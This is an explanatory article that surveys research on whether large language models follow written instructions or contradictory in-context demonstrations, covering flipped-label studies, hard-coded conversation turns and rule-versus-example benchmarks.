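# When Demonstrations Contradict Instructions: Which Do Large Language Models Follow?

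## Instructions, demonstrations and prior habits

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. People direct it through a prompt, the text it receives before it starts writing. A prompt can contain instructions, which state what the model should do. It can also contain demonstrations, which show the behavior, for example through a few solved problems or replies that the model appears to have given earlier in a conversation. Instructions and demonstrations usually agree. When they conflict, researchers can learn from the model's output which had more influence.

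### How a prompt comes to steer a model

Developers train a model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, an algorithm uses enormous quantities of text to adjust the model's weights (the numerical strengths of its internal connections) so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a base model, which has broad information but no particular tendency to follow instructions. Given a question, a base model may continue with an answer or with more questions, since real text contains both. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) note in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* that pretraining mainly teaches plausible continuation, which does not guarantee that a model will follow a request or even infer the task behind it.

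Post-training, the second stage, turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the base model further on chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good responses (supervised fine-tuning). They also use reinforcement learning, rewarding the outputs they want and penalizing others based on human preferences or automatic checks, such as whether code works.

A model's weights stay fixed after training, but the prompt still changes what the model does. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which tested GPT-3, distinguished prompts by how many demonstrations they contain: zero-shot prompts have only a natural-language instruction, one-shot prompts have one demonstration, and few-shot prompts have as many as the model's input can hold, typically 10 to 100 at the time. Picking up a task from the prompt, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning.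 Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues point out in *The Prompt Report* (2024) that the word "learning" can mislead, because the model may already have acquired the skill in training, in which case the prompt only specifies the task.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, derive a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt from the training objective. Pretraining minimizes a sum of terms c(ℓ), one for each position ℓ in a text, where c(ℓ) measures the model's expected error in predicting the token at that position from everything before it. No term can fall below h(ℓ), the real uncertainty about the token given the preceding text. If the source keeps the same statistics throughout, h(ℓ+1) ≤ h(ℓ), so more preceding text never makes the next token harder to predict on average. A model that comes close to the minimum therefore has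 to use earlier text to narrow down what sort of text it is reading. One of their toy cases mixes a source about Harry Potter with a source about Willy Wonka, and a good predictor has to work out from the earlier tokens which it is reading. A run of French replies narrows the possibilities in much the same way. The proof covers text that resembles the training data. Riechers and colleagues leave open what happens with other prompts, which may well include prompts built to contradict themselves.

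Chat systems arrange the prompt as a conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever builds an application on the model, user messages from the end user, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs the model has called. Many other systems have no separate developer role, and researchers generally call the standing text at the top the "system prompt". Few-shot examples can go inside any of the written messages, or a developer can format them as earlier exchanges. The second option works because the application, not the model, sets each message's role, so a developer can send assistant messages that the model never generated. A hard-coded turn is an assistant reply that an experimenter writes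 and inserts this way.

### Three influences on one output

An instruction is wording in the prompt that states what the model should do. A demonstration is material in the prompt that shows the behavior, such as a solved example, an earlier reply or a logged action. The boundary is a little blurry. Schulhoff and colleagues give the example of a prompt that consists of "Night: Noche" followed by "Morning:". It contains no request but still sets the task of translating English into Spanish. It counts as a demonstration because the reader has to infer the task.

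The third influence is the prior, or what the model would do from training alone, without the instruction or the demonstration. It includes factual beliefs, the ordinary meanings of words, and habits from post-training, such as answering questions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the intended version of such habits as defaults, the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference.

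One condition in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) combines an instruction, demonstrations and a prior habit. The user tells the model to translate every question into Russian instead of answering it. In a series of hard-coded turns that follow, the assistant translates each question into French. Finally, the user asks how many teeth an adult human has. Without the instruction or the history, an ordinary assistant would reply in English that the number is 32.

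| Output | What it matches | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The question, translated into Russian | Instruction | The stated rule prevailed over the earlier replies |
| The question, translated into French | Demonstrations | The earlier replies prevailed over the stated rule |
| "32", in English | Prior | Neither one displaced the habit of answering |
| An answer, in Russian | Instruction for the language, prior for the task | The model took up half of the rule |
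| An answer, in French | Demonstrations for the language, prior for the task | The model took up half of the pattern |
| Both translations | Instruction and demonstrations | The model combined the two and did not choose |
| A query about which language the user wants | None of the three | The model raised the conflict with the user |

A researcher who allowed only for Russian and French could not classify the English answer, so it helps to count three influences instead of two. Half-and-half outputs are also a problem because Camassa and Shiller score this condition with software that detects the reply's dominant language. That software would accept a Russian sentence about 32 teeth even though the user asked for a translation. The instruction and the demonstrations both call for translating the question, contrary to the model's prior habit, and differ only on the language.

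In other designs, the model's prior habit matches either the instruction or the demonstrations, which can make the result misleading. Suppose an instruction asks for the opposite of a review's true sentiment while the examples show the true sentiment. A model that outputs the true sentiment may have followed the examples, or it may have ignored the whole prompt and classified the review as usual. Farajidizaji and Raina isolate the second possibility by leaving out demonstrations. They ask models to pick a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, report the opposite sentiment, or give twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They then consider only items the model answers correctly under the ordinary instruction, and measure how often it gives the same answer when the instruction calls for a different one. Without this restriction, a model that cannot do arithmetic would seem to follow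 the altered instruction, because it rarely gives the problem's correct answer under any instruction.

Other researchers classify these conflicts differently. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) separates cases where the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training from cases where several demonstrations contradict one another. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) is closer to the three-way division. It treats a model's reading of a prompt as an interaction between an explicit rule and one demonstrated usage, in which meanings learned in pretraining limit what the model picks up from either.

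### What a conflict trial needs

In a conflict trial, the instruction and the demonstrations call for different outputs, so the model's output shows which it followed. *When Specifications Conflict* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as functions f₁ and f₂ from inputs to outputs, and requires a query q* for which f₁(q*) ≠ f₂(q*). Careless designs can easily break this condition. If the written rule is to double a number but the examples all add two, the input 2 gives 4 either way, so the trial can't show which the model followed. The input 5 can, because doubling gives 10 and adding two gives 7. Wang and colleagues also keep q* out of the examples so that the model cannot copy a listed result.

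The scoring needs a category for outputs that match neither side, preferably divided into subcategories. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) study instructions that contradict each other and sort the remaining replies into unresolved ones, clean answers that no instruction asked for, replies that give two answers, and replies that take no action. A prompt that demands a definite answer also leaves no room for a sensible reaction to contradictory orders, so Wang and colleagues ran a variant in which the model could reply "uncertain".

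Researchers also have to establish that the model can follow both the instruction and the demonstrations. Laddha and colleagues present every option alone as a control. In the translation example, a French output would be little evidence of a preference if the model could not write Russian. Similarly, if the model cannot infer the rule from the demonstrations when nothing contradicts them, following the instruction does not show a preference.

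Order and position are harder to control. A system prompt comes first, carries the system role and reads like a policy. Laddha and colleagues observe that any of these features may be the cause when a model departs from the prompt, so they hold the wording fixed and vary its position and label. Experiments that place rules and examples side by side can present them in both orders and swap the behavior each describes, as Wang and colleagues do. This is harder in conversations, where each additional French reply adds evidence for French and also pushes the instruction to use Russian further back. A comparison history of the same length that does not contradict the instruction would help separate the two effects.

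The instruction-following rate is the share of conflict trials in which the output matches the instruction. Its value depends on whether the total includes outputs that match neither the instruction nor the demonstrations. Suppose the instruction asks for Russian, the demonstrations are in French, and 100 trials produce 45 Russian translations, 35 French ones and 20 other outputs. The rate is 45% of all trials, but 56% of the 80 trials that matched either side. Camassa and Shiller, Laddha and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all exclude the "neither" outputs in their main comparisons, so a reader needs the share of those outputs alongside the rate.

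The crossover count is the smallest tested number of contrary demonstrations at which the instruction-following rate is 50% or less, so it depends on which numbers are tested. Camassa and Shiller use conversations with 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 11, 16, 22, 31, 43 and 50 hard-coded turns. A crossover count of 16 in their data means that the rate was above 50% at 11 turns and 50% or less at 16. A model whose rate stays above 50% through 50 turns has no crossover count. An average rate over all the tested counts also depends on which counts are tested, and half of these twelve are 8 or lower.

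### Four kinds of demonstration

Researchers use "demonstration" for at least four kinds of material, which differ in how much they reveal about what the prompt writer wants.

Labelled examples pair an input with a category, such as a film review marked "positive" or "negative". The prompt's author selected them to convey the task, so the labels are normally good evidence of what the author wants. Flipped labels, which an experimenter has systematically reversed, are harder to interpret, because either the author uses "negative" in some private sense or the data contain an error. Often no instruction settles the matter, and the conflict is then mainly between the examples and the model's prior.

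Input-output examples are pairs too, but the author offers them to specify a rule, such as how to transform a number or sort a list. They include visible unit tests, which are small automatic checks that code returns the expected result. Such examples give exact outputs for the cases they list but don't settle what should happen in other cases. The pairs 1→2 and 2→4, for instance, fit both doubling the input and raising two to the power of the input. An expected result that somebody wrote down is fairly strong evidence of intent, although Wang and colleagues caution that tests may be incomplete, out of date or wrong.

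The assistant's earlier replies show what the assistant did, but they are only indirect evidence of what the user wants. The user did not write them and may not have liked them, though someone who keeps asking questions after forty replies in French, without complaint, perhaps finds French acceptable. The *Model Spec* places assistant messages in its lowest category, "No Authority". However, developers sometimes insert hard-coded assistant turns as few-shot examples, and the message format does not distinguish these from old mistakes.

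An agent's past actions reflect what people want even less directly than demonstrations do. An agent is a model that acts through tools. It requests an operation, the application adds the result to the conversation, and the model chooses its next step from this longer record, called the action history. Suppose the operator's policy requires new files to go into one folder, but the action history shows the agent saving eleven files in another. Nobody wrote that history to explain what the operator wants, but it may still contain relevant facts, such as that the first folder rejected a write. Having eleven files in the second folder can also make it more useful to save the twelfth there. An agent that repeats a past action may therefore be responding to facts like these, not merely imitating what it did before.

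### Whether a conflict has a right answer

Whether a higher instruction-following rate is better depends on whether the mistake is in the instruction or the demonstrations, which may not be clear from the prompt. A user who asks for decades "in descending order" but gives a sample list running from 1950 to 1980 has probably picked the wrong word, and the sample shows the intended order. If a user writes this year's rule above last year's examples, the rule is correct and the examples are out of date.

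OpenAI's *Model Spec* directs the assistant to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and mentions a user who forgets a "not" or includes contradictory information. In such cases, the assistant should lean toward asking before any action that could have serious consequences. OpenAI's 2026 account describes the specification's examples as aids to interpretation that show how a principle applies near a difficult boundary. On that view, a well-chosen example is part of what the rule means, so a reader who relied on the wording alone would misread it.

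Ranking sources by authority settles only some conflicts. If assistant and tool messages have no authority, a standing instruction should prevail over earlier replies and logged actions, at least if the goal is to do what the author asked. The ranking does not help when one author writes both a rule and the examples beneath it in the same message. Wang and colleagues conclude that when software documentation and tests conflict, a reliable system should decide by context rather than always favor one side.

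In the translation example, the case for Russian is fairly strong, since the user asked for every question to be answered in Russian and nobody asked for French. Still, a reasoning trace that Camassa and Shiller reproduce alternates between attributing the mistake to the user's instruction and to the assistant's replies. Camassa and Shiller also tried a version of the instruction that tells the model about the hard-coding, which leaves little reason to read the French replies as a sign of what the user wants.

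## Flipped labels: examples against what the model already believes

When an experimenter flips the labels on a set of example film reviews and asks a model to classify a new one, the label that fits the examples is the opposite of the one the model would give based on its prior.

### Random labels

Early evidence suggested that the labels hardly mattered. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 examples per prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones. They tested six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 datasets, though they ran the largest models on only six of the datasets. Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks.

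Min and colleagues also tried making every label wrong. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the improvement from examples on multiple-choice questions, but its classification performance fell by nearly 10%. Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show a model which answers are available, what the inputs look like and how to lay out a reply, while the skill itself comes from training.

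Random labels are only a mild contradiction, however. In a two-class task about half of them are correct, and the wrong ones follow no pattern, so the model can't learn a competing rule from them. Even so, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed the finding by Min and colleagues that random labels have little effect. They measured how much probability a model gave to the correct label, which can change a lot while the top answer stays the same, and they tested every number of examples that fit in the prompt. Random labels worsened this measure on all nine tasks for LLaMA-2 70B, the most capable model they tested. Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues saw little effect partly because they stopped at 16 examples, used mostly smaller models and included tasks on which the models were close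 to guessing.

Kossen and colleagues also built a task that could not have been in any model's training data. The examples were private messages between two of the paper's authors, and the model had to identify which of them wrote a new message. The models did better than chance, which required them to learn from the labels.

### Reversing every label

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reports the best-known test with flipped labels. It covers OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex models and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM on seven tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews and of financial news, telling subjective from objective sentences, sorting questions by type, spotting duplicate questions, judging whether one sentence implies another, and detecting hate speech. Each prompt had 16 examples per class, or 32 in a two-class task, and each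 dataset supplied 100 test items.

The experimenters flipped a rising share of the example labels, from none to all. They left out the question-sorting task because it has six classes and no obvious way to flip its labels. For PaLM, they also left out the implication task because its prompts were too long.

Lu and colleagues scored the answers against the true labels, so a low score can mean that the model followed the examples. A model that ignores fully flipped examples keeps its usual accuracy, while one that is confused by them guesses between the two labels and scores near 50%. To score far below 50%, a model has to tell good reviews from bad ones and then give the opposite label, which only the examples call for. If a model normally gets 80% right and then reverses every answer, it scores 20%. Accuracy doesn't show exactly how often a model followed the examples, because small models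 sometimes gave a reply that was neither label, which also lowers the score.

The accuracy of InstructGPT's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped, most of the way to the 9.7% that a perfect reversal would have produced. PaLM models fell as low as 31%. The accuracy of small models barely changed and often didn't fall below 50% even when every label was wrong. The GPT-3 models fell to about 50% but no further, which suggests that flipped examples could cancel their prior without replacing it.

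Lu and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges as models get larger, but their evidence is somewhat less clear. They class the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, as "small" because it behaves like the small models, even though it is bigger than the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. That makes the claim partly true by definition. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so the order within those families is an assumption. PaLM gives the cleanest comparison, since its versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters shared their training data and procedure.

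The effect of flipping labels also depended on the task. When the labels were "subjective" and "objective", flipping them lowered the accuracy of every model, including the small ones. Lu and colleagues do not know why. They did not test whether the models had weaker prior associations with those two labels, which would explain the result.

Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. No Flan-PaLM model scored below chance, even when every label was flipped. The prompts contained no instructions, so this is not evidence that the models prefer instructions to examples.

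### Labels without a meaning

A model may fail to follow flipped labels because its prior is too strong, or because it cannot learn any new mapping from examples. To separate these explanations, Lu and colleagues replaced the labels with words unrelated to the task, such as "foo" for negative reviews and "bar" for positive ones. With these labels, the model's knowledge of what "positive" means neither helps nor hinders it.

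The comparison is especially clear for text-curie-001, a middle-sized InstructGPT model. It classified 94% of film reviews correctly with "foo" and "bar" as labels, but its score at following flipped labels was 74 points lower. It could evidently learn a mapping from the examples, so its prior must have stopped it from adopting the flipped one. Other models had trouble learning the mapping itself. On the implication task with unrelated labels, PaLM stayed around chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and did well only at 540 billion.

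Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM with unrelated labels, by 9.6 points at the smallest size, but worse with flipped labels. Lu and colleagues infer that instruction tuning improved learning from examples but strengthened reliance on word meanings even more.

In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), an overlapping team at Google, then tried to train a model to rely more on the examples. They observed that ordinary instruction tuning never forces a model to use the examples, because the instruction and the label words already reveal the task. They therefore trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 datasets with the instructions removed and the labels replaced by arbitrary numbers, words and strings of letters, so that the model could work out the task only from the examples.

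The training included no flipped labels, but it still made the models better at following them. In this experiment the team also flipped the labels of the test items, so a high score means the model followed the examples, the reverse of the earlier scoring. Average scores rose by 26.5 points for the model with 8 billion parameters, 33.7 points at 62 billion and 34.0 points at 540 billion. But the scores started so low that the average was still not significantly better than guessing, although the models clearly beat guessing on a few datasets. The training also lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 63.9% to 57.6% when it was given an instruction and ordinary labels, where its prior was useful.

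### Can small models do it?

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, using 1, 2, 4 or 8 examples. With flipped labels, he reports a "semantic override rate" of zero for every model and task. He concludes that examples can strengthen what a model already does but cannot change what its label words mean.

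The zero follows from how he defines the rate. Let y* be the true label of an item and φ(y*) the label that the flipped examples assign to it. The override rate is the share of items on which the model's output equals both y* and φ(y*). Flipping always changes the label, so φ(y*) ≠ y* and no output can equal both. A model would therefore score zero whether it followed the flipped examples perfectly or ignored them. Elsewhere the paper describes the rate as counting answers that are correct under the flipped mapping, which would be a sensible measure but doesn't match the formula.

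The accuracy figures in the same paper are more informative. Krishna Kumar leaves out unclassifiable replies, so in a two-class task every wrong answer matches the flipped label. With eight flipped examples, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B correctly labelled 37.4% of film-review snippets, so it gave the flipped label for 62.6% of them. It gave the flipped label for 65.4% of hate-speech items. Even Gemma 3 1B gave the flipped label for 64.1% of hate-speech items, though for only 33.1% of film reviews. These models fall well short of a full reversal, but several override their prior by the standard that Lu and colleagues used.

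The same reasoning does not work with more than two classes. Krishna Kumar replaced each of four news topic labels with the next one. The instruction-tuned Llama model then gave the true topic for 43.9% of articles and the topic the examples called for in only 20.8%. The remaining third or so matched neither, so the accuracy below 50% mostly reflected confusion.

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) separately measured how strongly the examples and the meanings of the label words influence Qwen3 base models. Each prompt had twelve examples that classified sentences by topic, language, sentiment, or whether they were questions, and appeared once with ordinary labels and once with the labels swapped. They calculated a margin for each version, which is the log-probability of the label the examples support minus that of the other label, in natural-log units (nats). With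 ordinary labels, the examples and the word meanings favor the same label, so the margin is R + P, where R is the contribution of the examples and P is the contribution of the meanings. With flipped labels, they favor opposite labels, so the margin is R − P. R is therefore half the sum of the two margins, and P is half their difference.

| Model size | Margin, ordinary labels | Margin, flipped labels | Part following examples (R) | Part following word meaning (P) |
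|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | +0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | +0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | +1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

Both parts grow with model size, but the part that follows the examples grows faster. The two cancel out in the smallest model. At 8 billion parameters, the average margin is 1.05, which makes the flipped label about 2.9 times as probable as the true one. These results agree with Lu and colleagues on the direction of the size effect, but not on a fixed size at which it starts. They also count against the idea that instruction tuning always removes the ability to follow flipped labels, because R was still slightly larger than P in the instruction-tuned 4-billion-parameter model.

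Two other studies find that small models follow contrary labels, but each measures something slightly different. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) tested consistently flipped labels on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, including some that do not use the standard transformer design. All of them scored better at the flipped task with examples than without. The baseline is low, though, because a model without examples gives mostly true labels, which count as wrong here. Its score could therefore improve even if the examples only moved it toward random guessing.

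*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight examples that all had the same label. When the test item belonged to the other class, accuracy was 12% or less in every model, compared with 51% to 86% with balanced labels. In Qwen3 8B, accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight examples had the misleading label and 0% when all eight did. A single correct example just before the test item raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same example at the start of the list had no effect. These models stopped giving the true label, but a rule like "always answer cat" is much easier to learn than a reversal because the model can follow it without reading the test item.

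### Many examples

In Krishna Kumar's data, most models were still moving toward the flipped labels when he stopped at eight examples, but adding more might not complete the reversal. Kossen and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, using as many examples as the prompt could hold. When the labels opposed the models' prior, performance improved at first and then typically leveled off before the models had fully adopted the new labels.

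This is compatible with text-davinci-002's result, because the two papers apply different standards. Lu and colleagues test whether accuracy against the true labels falls below chance, while Kossen and colleagues test whether enough examples eventually make a model follow any label rule it is given. A model can meet the first standard without meeting the second, as text-davinci-002 arguably did when its accuracy stopped at 22.5%.

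Researchers disagree about whether hundreds of examples can overcome a model's biases. Liu cites *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) as showing that many examples can. Krishna Kumar cites the same paper as showing that biases are hard to overcome in smaller models, even with hundreds of examples. Both descriptions could be right if the outcome depends on model size.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tests a similar conflict in models that take images as well as text, using counterfactual images, for which the answer that training would suggest is wrong. Going from no examples to 16 greatly raised the probability that the study's Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 models gave to the correct answer, and left the probabilities for real images largely unchanged. But the correct answer was visible in the picture, whereas nothing in a favorable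 film review supports the flipped label "negative".

Krishna Kumar, Gao and Gao, Liu, and Wang, Tse and Zhu all used open models with at most 12 billion parameters. Their results show that a model doesn't have to be enormous to follow flipped labels, but they are weak evidence about how the largest current models behave.

### From flipped labels to instructions

Results like these can seem to answer the question of whether models follow demonstrations or instructions. The argument would go as follows:

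1. Large models follow flipped labels.
2. Flipped labels contradict something that would otherwise determine the answer.
3. Therefore, large models favor examples over instructions.

The first premise is roughly true, at least for some large models and tasks, and the second is true. The conclusion does not follow, because the flipped labels contradicted the model's prior beliefs rather than an instruction. The prompts that Lu and colleagues print consist of pairs of lines such as "Input: a pale imitation" and "Output: Negative Sentiment". They contain no instruction to classify reviews, let alone to classify them truthfully. Gao and Gao's prompts also contain no instruction, only a sentence, an arrow and a label on each line.

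Lu and colleagues' experiment could not show whether a model gives more weight to instructions or to examples, because its prompts contained no instructions. A model that gives the most weight to instructions, then to examples, and the least to its prior would follow the flipped labels, but so would a model that ranks examples first, instructions second and its prior last. The two would differ only if the prompt also told them to give each review's true sentiment. Flan-PaLM's results suggest that its prior outweighed the examples, but they likewise leave open where an instruction would have ranked.

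Gao and Gao's arithmetic illustrates the same point. If an instruction to use the labels in their ordinary sense contributed its own push, I, toward the true label, and the influences simply added up, the margin with flipped labels would be R − P − I. For the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, that is 1.05 − I, so the model would favor the true label if I were larger than 1.05 nats. The experiment didn't measure I, and the influences may not simply add up.

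Label words such as "Negative Sentiment" indicate what the task is, but they don't make a flipped-label experiment a test of instructions. The words only name the available answers. A reader has to supply their usual meaning from prior knowledge, which is the influence that flipping them is meant to test. Demonstrations that override a prior would not necessarily override an instruction. Concluding that they would assumes that priors are harder to overcome than instructions. That assumption needs its own evidence, and it is doubtful for assistants in particular, since developers train them to let instructions change what they would otherwise do.

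Leaving out the instruction can also lower a model's score substantially, even when the prompt includes labelled examples. Wei, Hou and colleagues compared prompts with and without an instruction, using arbitrary labels that gave no hint of the task. Before symbol tuning, the largest Flan-PaLM model scored 70.7% with the instruction and 58.1% without it. The instruction and the examples agreed in those prompts, so the difference doesn't show which the model would follow if they conflicted.

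### Adding an instruction

Krishna Kumar's experiment comes closest to the missing test, although he presents it as a test of word meanings. Each of his film-review prompts begins by telling the model to classify the review's sentiment as POS or NEG, and flipped examples follow. Read literally, the instruction calls for the true label, so each test item is a conflict trial and accuracy doubles as the instruction-following rate. These are his rates for film-review snippets, in percent:

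| Model | 1 flipped example | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3 | 78.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 76.1 | 71.7 | 68.0 | 55.8 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 87.3 | 87.0 | 80.7 | 60.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |
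| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 84.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |

The crossover count is 8 for both versions of Llama 3.1, and the other six models have none within the tested range. Flipped examples gained influence despite the instruction at the top of the prompt, but for most of these models they did not outweigh it.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the instruction, because the models' prior also favors the true label and Krishna Kumar did not test flipped examples without an instruction. Gemma 3 4B's rate of 81.6% might reflect close attention to the instruction, or a strong prior that would have produced the same answers without it. The prompt's author might also be using "POS" with a nonstandard meaning, in which case the examples explain the instruction and a model that gives flipped labels is following both.

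Some of Krishna Kumar's prompts for IMDB, another of his datasets, may have lost their instruction. He limited prompts with examples to 2,048 tokens and cut any excess from the left, where the instruction is, and eight full-length film reviews can exceed that limit. The snippets in the table are short enough to avoid this.

Kossen and colleagues also added wording to prompts whose labels opposed the prior, but they did so to help the models adopt the new labels. The wording improved the results, but the models still did not fully adopt the labels. This is evidence that some priors are hard to overcome even when the wording and the examples agree, though it does not show what happens when they disagree.

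A better test would use labels for which the model has no prior. An experimenter could tell the model to mark favorable reviews "foo" and unfavorable ones "bar", then supply examples that do the reverse. The ordinary meanings of the words would favor neither the instruction nor the examples. The experimenter would still need to run the instruction alone and the examples alone as controls, and to repeat the test with "foo" and "bar" swapped in case the model prefers one of the two words.

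## Input-output examples against a written rule

Pairs of arbitrary functions also prevent a model's prior from influencing a conflict trial, since nothing in its training favors 9x − 23 over 9x − 27. Wang and colleagues used such pairs to compare a written rule with input-output examples that imply a different answer from the rule's.

### Two functions and one query

The benchmark contains 550 conflicts, 50 in each of 11 families of functions. The families include linear and quadratic functions, threshold rules, number sequences, derivatives, shortest paths through a graph and matrix determinants. For each conflict, a program generates a function f₁, changes it slightly to get f₂, and finds a query for which the two give different outputs.

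One of the linear conflicts pairs f₁(x) = 9x − 23 with f₂(x) = 9x − 27. Suppose the prompt states f₁ as a rule but gives examples of f₂, such as 0 → −27, 2 → −9 and 5 → 18. If the model answers −158 for x = −15, it has followed the rule. If it answers −162, it has inferred f₂ from the examples. Most prompts in the benchmark have ten examples.

One such trial can't distinguish a preference for rules from a preference for whatever comes first in the prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore counterbalance the design. They run four trials per comparison, swapping both the order of the two specifications and the function that each one describes:

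| First in the prompt | Second in the prompt | Answer from the rule | Answer from the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: 9x − 23 | Examples of 9x − 27 | −158 | −162 |
| Examples of 9x − 23 | Rule: 9x − 27 | −162 | −158 |
| Rule: 9x − 27 | Examples of 9x − 23 | −162 | −158 |
| Examples of 9x − 27 | Rule: 9x − 23 | −158 | −162 |

A model that always follows whatever comes first would side with the rule in two of these trials and with the examples in the other two, and so would a model that always answers −158. Both would follow the rule 50% of the time, so a rate far from 50% suggests that the form of the specification affects the model's choice. However, rules and examples also differ in length and in how much information they carry, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and counterbalancing does not remove those differences.

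### How often models chose the rule

The written rules came in three forms: plain language without symbols, formal notation, and sentences that kept some of the notation. When the rule and the examples conflicted, models followed plain-language rules in 77.80% of attributable responses, meaning those that matched either the rule or the examples. They followed formal rules in 93.04% and sentences with notation in 93.27%.

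Individual models differed widely from these averages. Against a plain-language rule, Llama-3.3-70B chose the examples only 2.98% of the time, but GPT-5.4-nano chose them 55.64% of the time and GPT-5-nano 49.63%. The other models ranged from 6.16% to 26.29%. When the rule was written in formal notation, the range across all models narrowed to between 1.00% and 26.00%, so every model favored the rule over the examples.

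The form of the rule mattered at least as much as the difference between a written rule and examples. When both specifications were written rules, models followed formal notation over plain language in 87.45% of attributable responses, a wider margin than plain language had over examples. The results do not show a general preference for instructions.

Within a model family, more capable variants tended to follow the examples over the rule more often. With plain-language rules, the largest gap between variants was 29.35 percentage points for the GPT models, 11.12 for Llama and 8.10 for DeepSeek. The variants may differ in training as well as size, so the gaps don't show which is responsible.

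Order made little difference in most comparisons, where models chose the second specification between 51.30% and 54.53% of the time. The exception was the comparison between formal notation and sentences with notation, where they chose the second in 67.86% of attributable responses. Position apparently matters more when a model has no strong preference between the two forms.

When GPT-5-nano was allowed to answer "uncertain", it did so in 64.18% of trials that set formal notation against sentences with notation, but in only 1.59% of trials that set a plain-language rule against examples. Its choices between the rule and the examples had been split almost evenly, so it was not confidently favoring one side. Perhaps a model can see directly that two equations disagree, but has to test the examples against the rule to notice a conflict.

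### Ignoring examples or failing to learn from them

Every trial included both a written rule and input-output examples, so there is no score for the examples alone. A model may have chosen the rule only because it could not work out the function behind the examples.

Difficulty seems to matter. When examples conflicted with a plain-language description, models followed the examples most often for linear functions, derivatives and number sequences, where several did so about half the time or more. They did so much less often for shortest paths and determinants, which are harder to reconstruct from a few cases. Some answers matched neither function, most commonly when plain language opposed examples. Wang and colleagues inspected these answers and found that the models had usually failed to infer the function or had misapplied it.

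But an experiment with logical expressions shows that difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. Each of its 100 conflicts pairs a formula in four true-or-false variables with a truth table for a slightly different formula. The truth table is in effect a complete set of input-output examples, since it lists the result for all 16 combinations of values. Using the table only requires finding the right row, while using the formula requires a calculation. Models still followed the formula in 87.96% of attributable responses.

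A third experiment uses dosing and age limits from drug labels. All nine models favored the written rules, choosing the examples between 0.4% and 38.5% of the time. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem if the one conflict that Wang and colleagues print in full is typical. In that conflict, a drug's minimum age is 12 under one rule and 17 under the other, and the query is about a 14-year-old. In the examples for the higher limit, the drug is indicated at ages 21 and 27 but not at 13, which fits any minimum age from 14 to 21. The examples for the lower limit fit any minimum from 9 to 16. Neither set settles the query, so a model that tried to follow the examples would have to guess.

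### Taking up a rule when nothing contradicts it

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, measured how well models pick up a rule from examples when the written description allows it. One description asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list but doesn't say whether the remaining values should keep their original order or appear in ascending order. For the input [3, 1, 3, 2], one prompt gives the expected output [3, 1, 2], and an otherwise identical prompt gives [1, 2, 3].

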